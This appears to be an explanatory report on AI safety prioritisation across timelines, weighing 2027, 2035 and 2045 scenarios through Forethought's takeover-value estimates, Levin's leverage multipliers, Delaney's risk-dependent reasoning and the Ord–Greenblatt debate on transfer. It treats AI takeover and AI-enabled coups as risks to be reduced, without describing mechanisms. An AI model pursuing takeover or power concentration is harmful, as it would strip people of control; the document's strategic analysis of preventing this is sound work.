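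Another argument for the early scenario goes back at least to 2023. Suppose a planner has 500 researchers and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If it hasn't arrived after 10 years, all 500 will spend the second decade on the later scenario anyway. Splitting them equally now would therefore give the later scenario three times as much work (7,500 researcher-years against 2,500). The totals would be equal only if all 500 spent the first decade on the early scenario. If the field grows, the later scenario gets even more work.

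The main argument for the later scenario is that resources and understanding grow. Researchers train other researchers, and money earns returns. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's people and much of its money, at 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply two to six times over the eight years from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035. Researchers began publishing detailed work on AI-enabled coups only in the last few years, and with another decade they might find better ways to prevent them.

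### The value of avoiding a takeover

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote Forethought's comparison, thought that people had neglected another quantity. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, so

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

Taylor and MacAskill estimated the value of the future by multiplying the probabilities of four things going right. Each probability assumes that there is no takeover and that the things above it in the table have gone right. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's. The dates are when AI research becomes fully automated.

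| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| People think their values through and cooperate well | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
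| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55 to 90% more than in the 2045 one. The 2027 scenario is worth less mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because China is more likely to be ahead. Taylor gave China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead in the 2027 scenario, 30% in the 2035 one and 50% in the 2045 one. He thought such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time.

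Suppose someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. On Taylor's figures, that is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, they would have to cut the risk by about 1.3 points (0.0027 ÷ 0.21), or about 1.5 points on MacAskill's figures. These thresholds reflect only leverage, and they would double if the 2035 scenario were also twice as likely as the 2027 one.

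The value estimates are fragile. Most of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. With only the first two rows, 2035 would be ahead by about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor called the numbers in both later rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt "particularly un-confident" about the last row. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, and correcting this would cut 2035's lead over 2045 from 93% to 75%.

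MacAskill and Taylor had expected the later scenarios to look best, and they wrote that they could easily have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They consider the formula more important than the numbers, but they never estimated the other half of it, the amount of risk that anyone could remove in each scenario. That amount depends on neglectedness and on help from others, so the hardest question about leverage is still unanswered.

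They treated work on improving the future, such as preventing coups, separately. Its value is the improvement it brings multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. That chance is probably higher if AI comes later, so they tentatively advised people doing this work to focus on later scenarios, such as AI arriving in 2045.

### Why researchers and funders get different answers

MacAskill and Taylor found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could remove enough extra risk in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it. Money is harder to use at short notice because new projects take time to start and new staff need time to learn. A funder could not spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027.

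With more time, funders could increase their spending gradually. A slower takeoff might also give them a period when they could pay for AIs that do research as well as humans but remain under human control. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can run as many equally good copies as it can afford. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advised funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has acted with more urgency. It committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. One of its teams plans specifically for powerful AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. It also thinks money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues more strongly that donors should give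 early, since "the discount rate on spending is extremely high".

This conflicts with Forethought's advice less than it seems, because when to spend money is a separate question from which scenario to spend it on. A grant that helps start an organisation in 2026 could do most of its good in 2035.

The case for giving early depends on later donors, though. "We need unhobbled donors" predicts that AI fortunes will bring a wave of new money and that the new large funders will first choose among organisations that already exist. A small donor who starts an organisation now could then influence much larger sums. If the money comes late or goes to other causes, some of those organisations may not find the funding to grow. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for this money, but says it is unclear how much will arrive and when.

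Forethought's growth rate of 25% a year already looks low for funding. The funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though these totals include some double counting. At 25% a year, that increase would take about five years. The estimated number of people working on AI safety also rose by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Faster growth strengthens the case for the later scenarios, because the field would have far more money and people by then, but it also means that any one person's later work would matter less.

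Help can also come sooner than a scenario assumes. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, the American government makes no major investment in AI safety research and no binding international agreement exists. Both are still true in December 2026, but the administration has asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption and has reportedly held back several models. These steps make the early scenario less neglected than it looked in January.

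### How the years before 2029 get 44% of the weight

In June 2026 Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving put numbers on leverage in *Timelines to what?*. He thought people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, not when AI will reach some level of ability. He took his starting numbers from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt's forecasts implied roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But he expected many important decisions to come later, when people choose what to do with such powerful systems.

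Levin then multiplied each share by an estimate of how much a given amount of work would achieve.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The products add up to 1.03, and dividing each by that total gives the adjusted shares. The multipliers alone move the period before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest.

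Those multipliers came from the median answers to an internal Coefficient Giving survey in 2024, which asked "a slightly different question". Levin thought the arguments for larger ratios were about as good as those for smaller ones. The share before 2029 would be 24% with multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds, and 64% with multipliers of 6 and one-sixth.

Still, this is a big improvement on the 100-to-1 ratio of 2014, because forecasts can change the result. If only 7.5% of the important decisions fell before 2029, and the other periods' shares rose in proportion, the adjusted share for the period before 2029 would fall from 44% to 26%.

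Levin applied the shares to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year until 2036. In a simplified calculation, studying gives up the period before 2029 and adds 40% to the value of the next two periods. With the unadjusted shares, the person loses 15 points and gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, so the degree is worth it. With the adjusted shares, the person loses 44 points and gains about 17, so it is not worth it.

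The degree stops being worthwhile once the early multiplier is above 1.2 (18 ÷ 15). The conclusion therefore holds for multipliers well below 3, and would still hold despite a large error in the survey answers. The multiplier after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree has no effect by then.

The calculation is less useful for dividing a whole field's work. Levin's main reason for the high early multiplier is neglectedness, since later scenarios give world leaders and many other people time to get involved. But the survey was done before Coefficient Giving increased its AI safety spending about sixfold and set up a team for short timelines. As more people work on the years before 2029, each additional person adds less, and the multiplier should fall. Levin also wasn't sure the field's current division of work was far from his adjusted shares. If the two are already close, a multiplier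 from 2024 is a poor guide to where the next person should go.

### Delaney's considerations

In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Oscar Delaney observed that people had paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can influence. His reasons for acting on short timelines include that they are neglected and that they are easier to predict, because people know which companies, methods and politicians would matter in 2028 but can only guess for 2040.

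Several of Delaney's reasons for acting on longer timelines concern what people can do. Many in the field are still junior and will have more influence later. International agreements and new movements may need many steps that have to happen in order. The Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to adopt safety rules, so advocates could do better under a later one. And if most of the value lies in the very best futures, people may need more time to reach them, though he notes that autocracies might be more likely to lead by then.

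Two of his considerations depend on how dangerous AI is. If the overall danger is low, most of the remaining risk probably lies in the unusually early scenarios, so people should concentrate on those. If it is very high, the early scenarios may be nearly hopeless, so people should work on the later ones.

In a logistic model, a given amount of work changes the odds of disaster by a fixed proportion, so its effect on the probability p is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p). Work therefore has the most effect when disaster is about as likely as not.

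- If the risk is 20% in the early scenario and 2% in the later one, the same work does about eight times as much good in the early one (0.16 ÷ 0.02).
- If the risk is 95% early and 50% later, it does about five times as much good in the later one (0.25 ÷ 0.0475).

People who agree completely about timelines can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about risk.

Delaney leaned slightly towards short timelines and suggested focusing on perhaps the "30th percentile", the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI in question will have arrived. That date is early 2029 on Greenblatt's forecasts and probably around 2033 for Ord, whose median is 2038, though Ord's forecast is for a somewhat more powerful kind of AI. Because Delaney's adjustment is modest, these forecasts still matter. He also thought that different people should specialise in different timelines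 even if they share a forecast, with staff at AI companies working on the very short ones and high-school students on the longer ones.

### Whether short-timeline work transfers

Ord thinks experts disagree so much that everyone should hold "broad timelines", with substantial probability on both early and late dates. In January 2026, in the forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, he complained that hedging against early AI had become "more of a full-on bet". He thinks most governments give the early scenario too little attention, but that people who already worry about AI neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding organisations and new fields of research.

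In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that the chance that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. If the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the best quick one, it is still worth at least five times as much. This argument is sound, but only for people who have such an opportunity.

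In reply to Ord's case for broad timelines, Greenblatt argued that most people should still focus on short ones. He expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones without doing much harm there, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to short ones.

Nobody has measured how much value safety work keeps if AI comes earlier or later than the work assumed, but some invented numbers show that this can decide which work is better. Suppose early AI has a 40% chance and late AI a 60% chance, and a unit of work is worth 1 in the scenario it was meant for. If work on late AI keeps 20% of its value when AI comes early, its expected value is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.68. If work on early AI keeps 60% of its value when AI comes late, its expected value is 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.76, which makes it the better choice. If it keeps only 40%, its expected value is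 0.64, which makes it the worse choice.

Greenblatt's claim is most convincing for people and organisations. Researchers who learn to test today's models can move to other problems, and so can the institutes that train them. The claim is weaker for the research itself, because one likely reason for a long wait is that today's methods stop improving and developers need new ones. Detailed safety plans for language models would then lose much of their value, just as much of MIRI's work on self-rewriting programs lost its value.

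A reader of Greenblatt's reply also doubted that work on short timelines does little harm. The reader argued that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early AI to justify building more powerful systems themselves, which speeds everyone up. Another reader answered that such companies would race no matter what reasons they gave.

Long-term research may also be more useful in a short timeline than Greenblatt suggests. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could start research today that AI agents would finish in a couple of years. But the agents would pursue it only if the people running AI companies, or the AI systems they defer to, thought it worthwhile. Researchers with unusual ideas would therefore have to persuade those companies before research automation begins.
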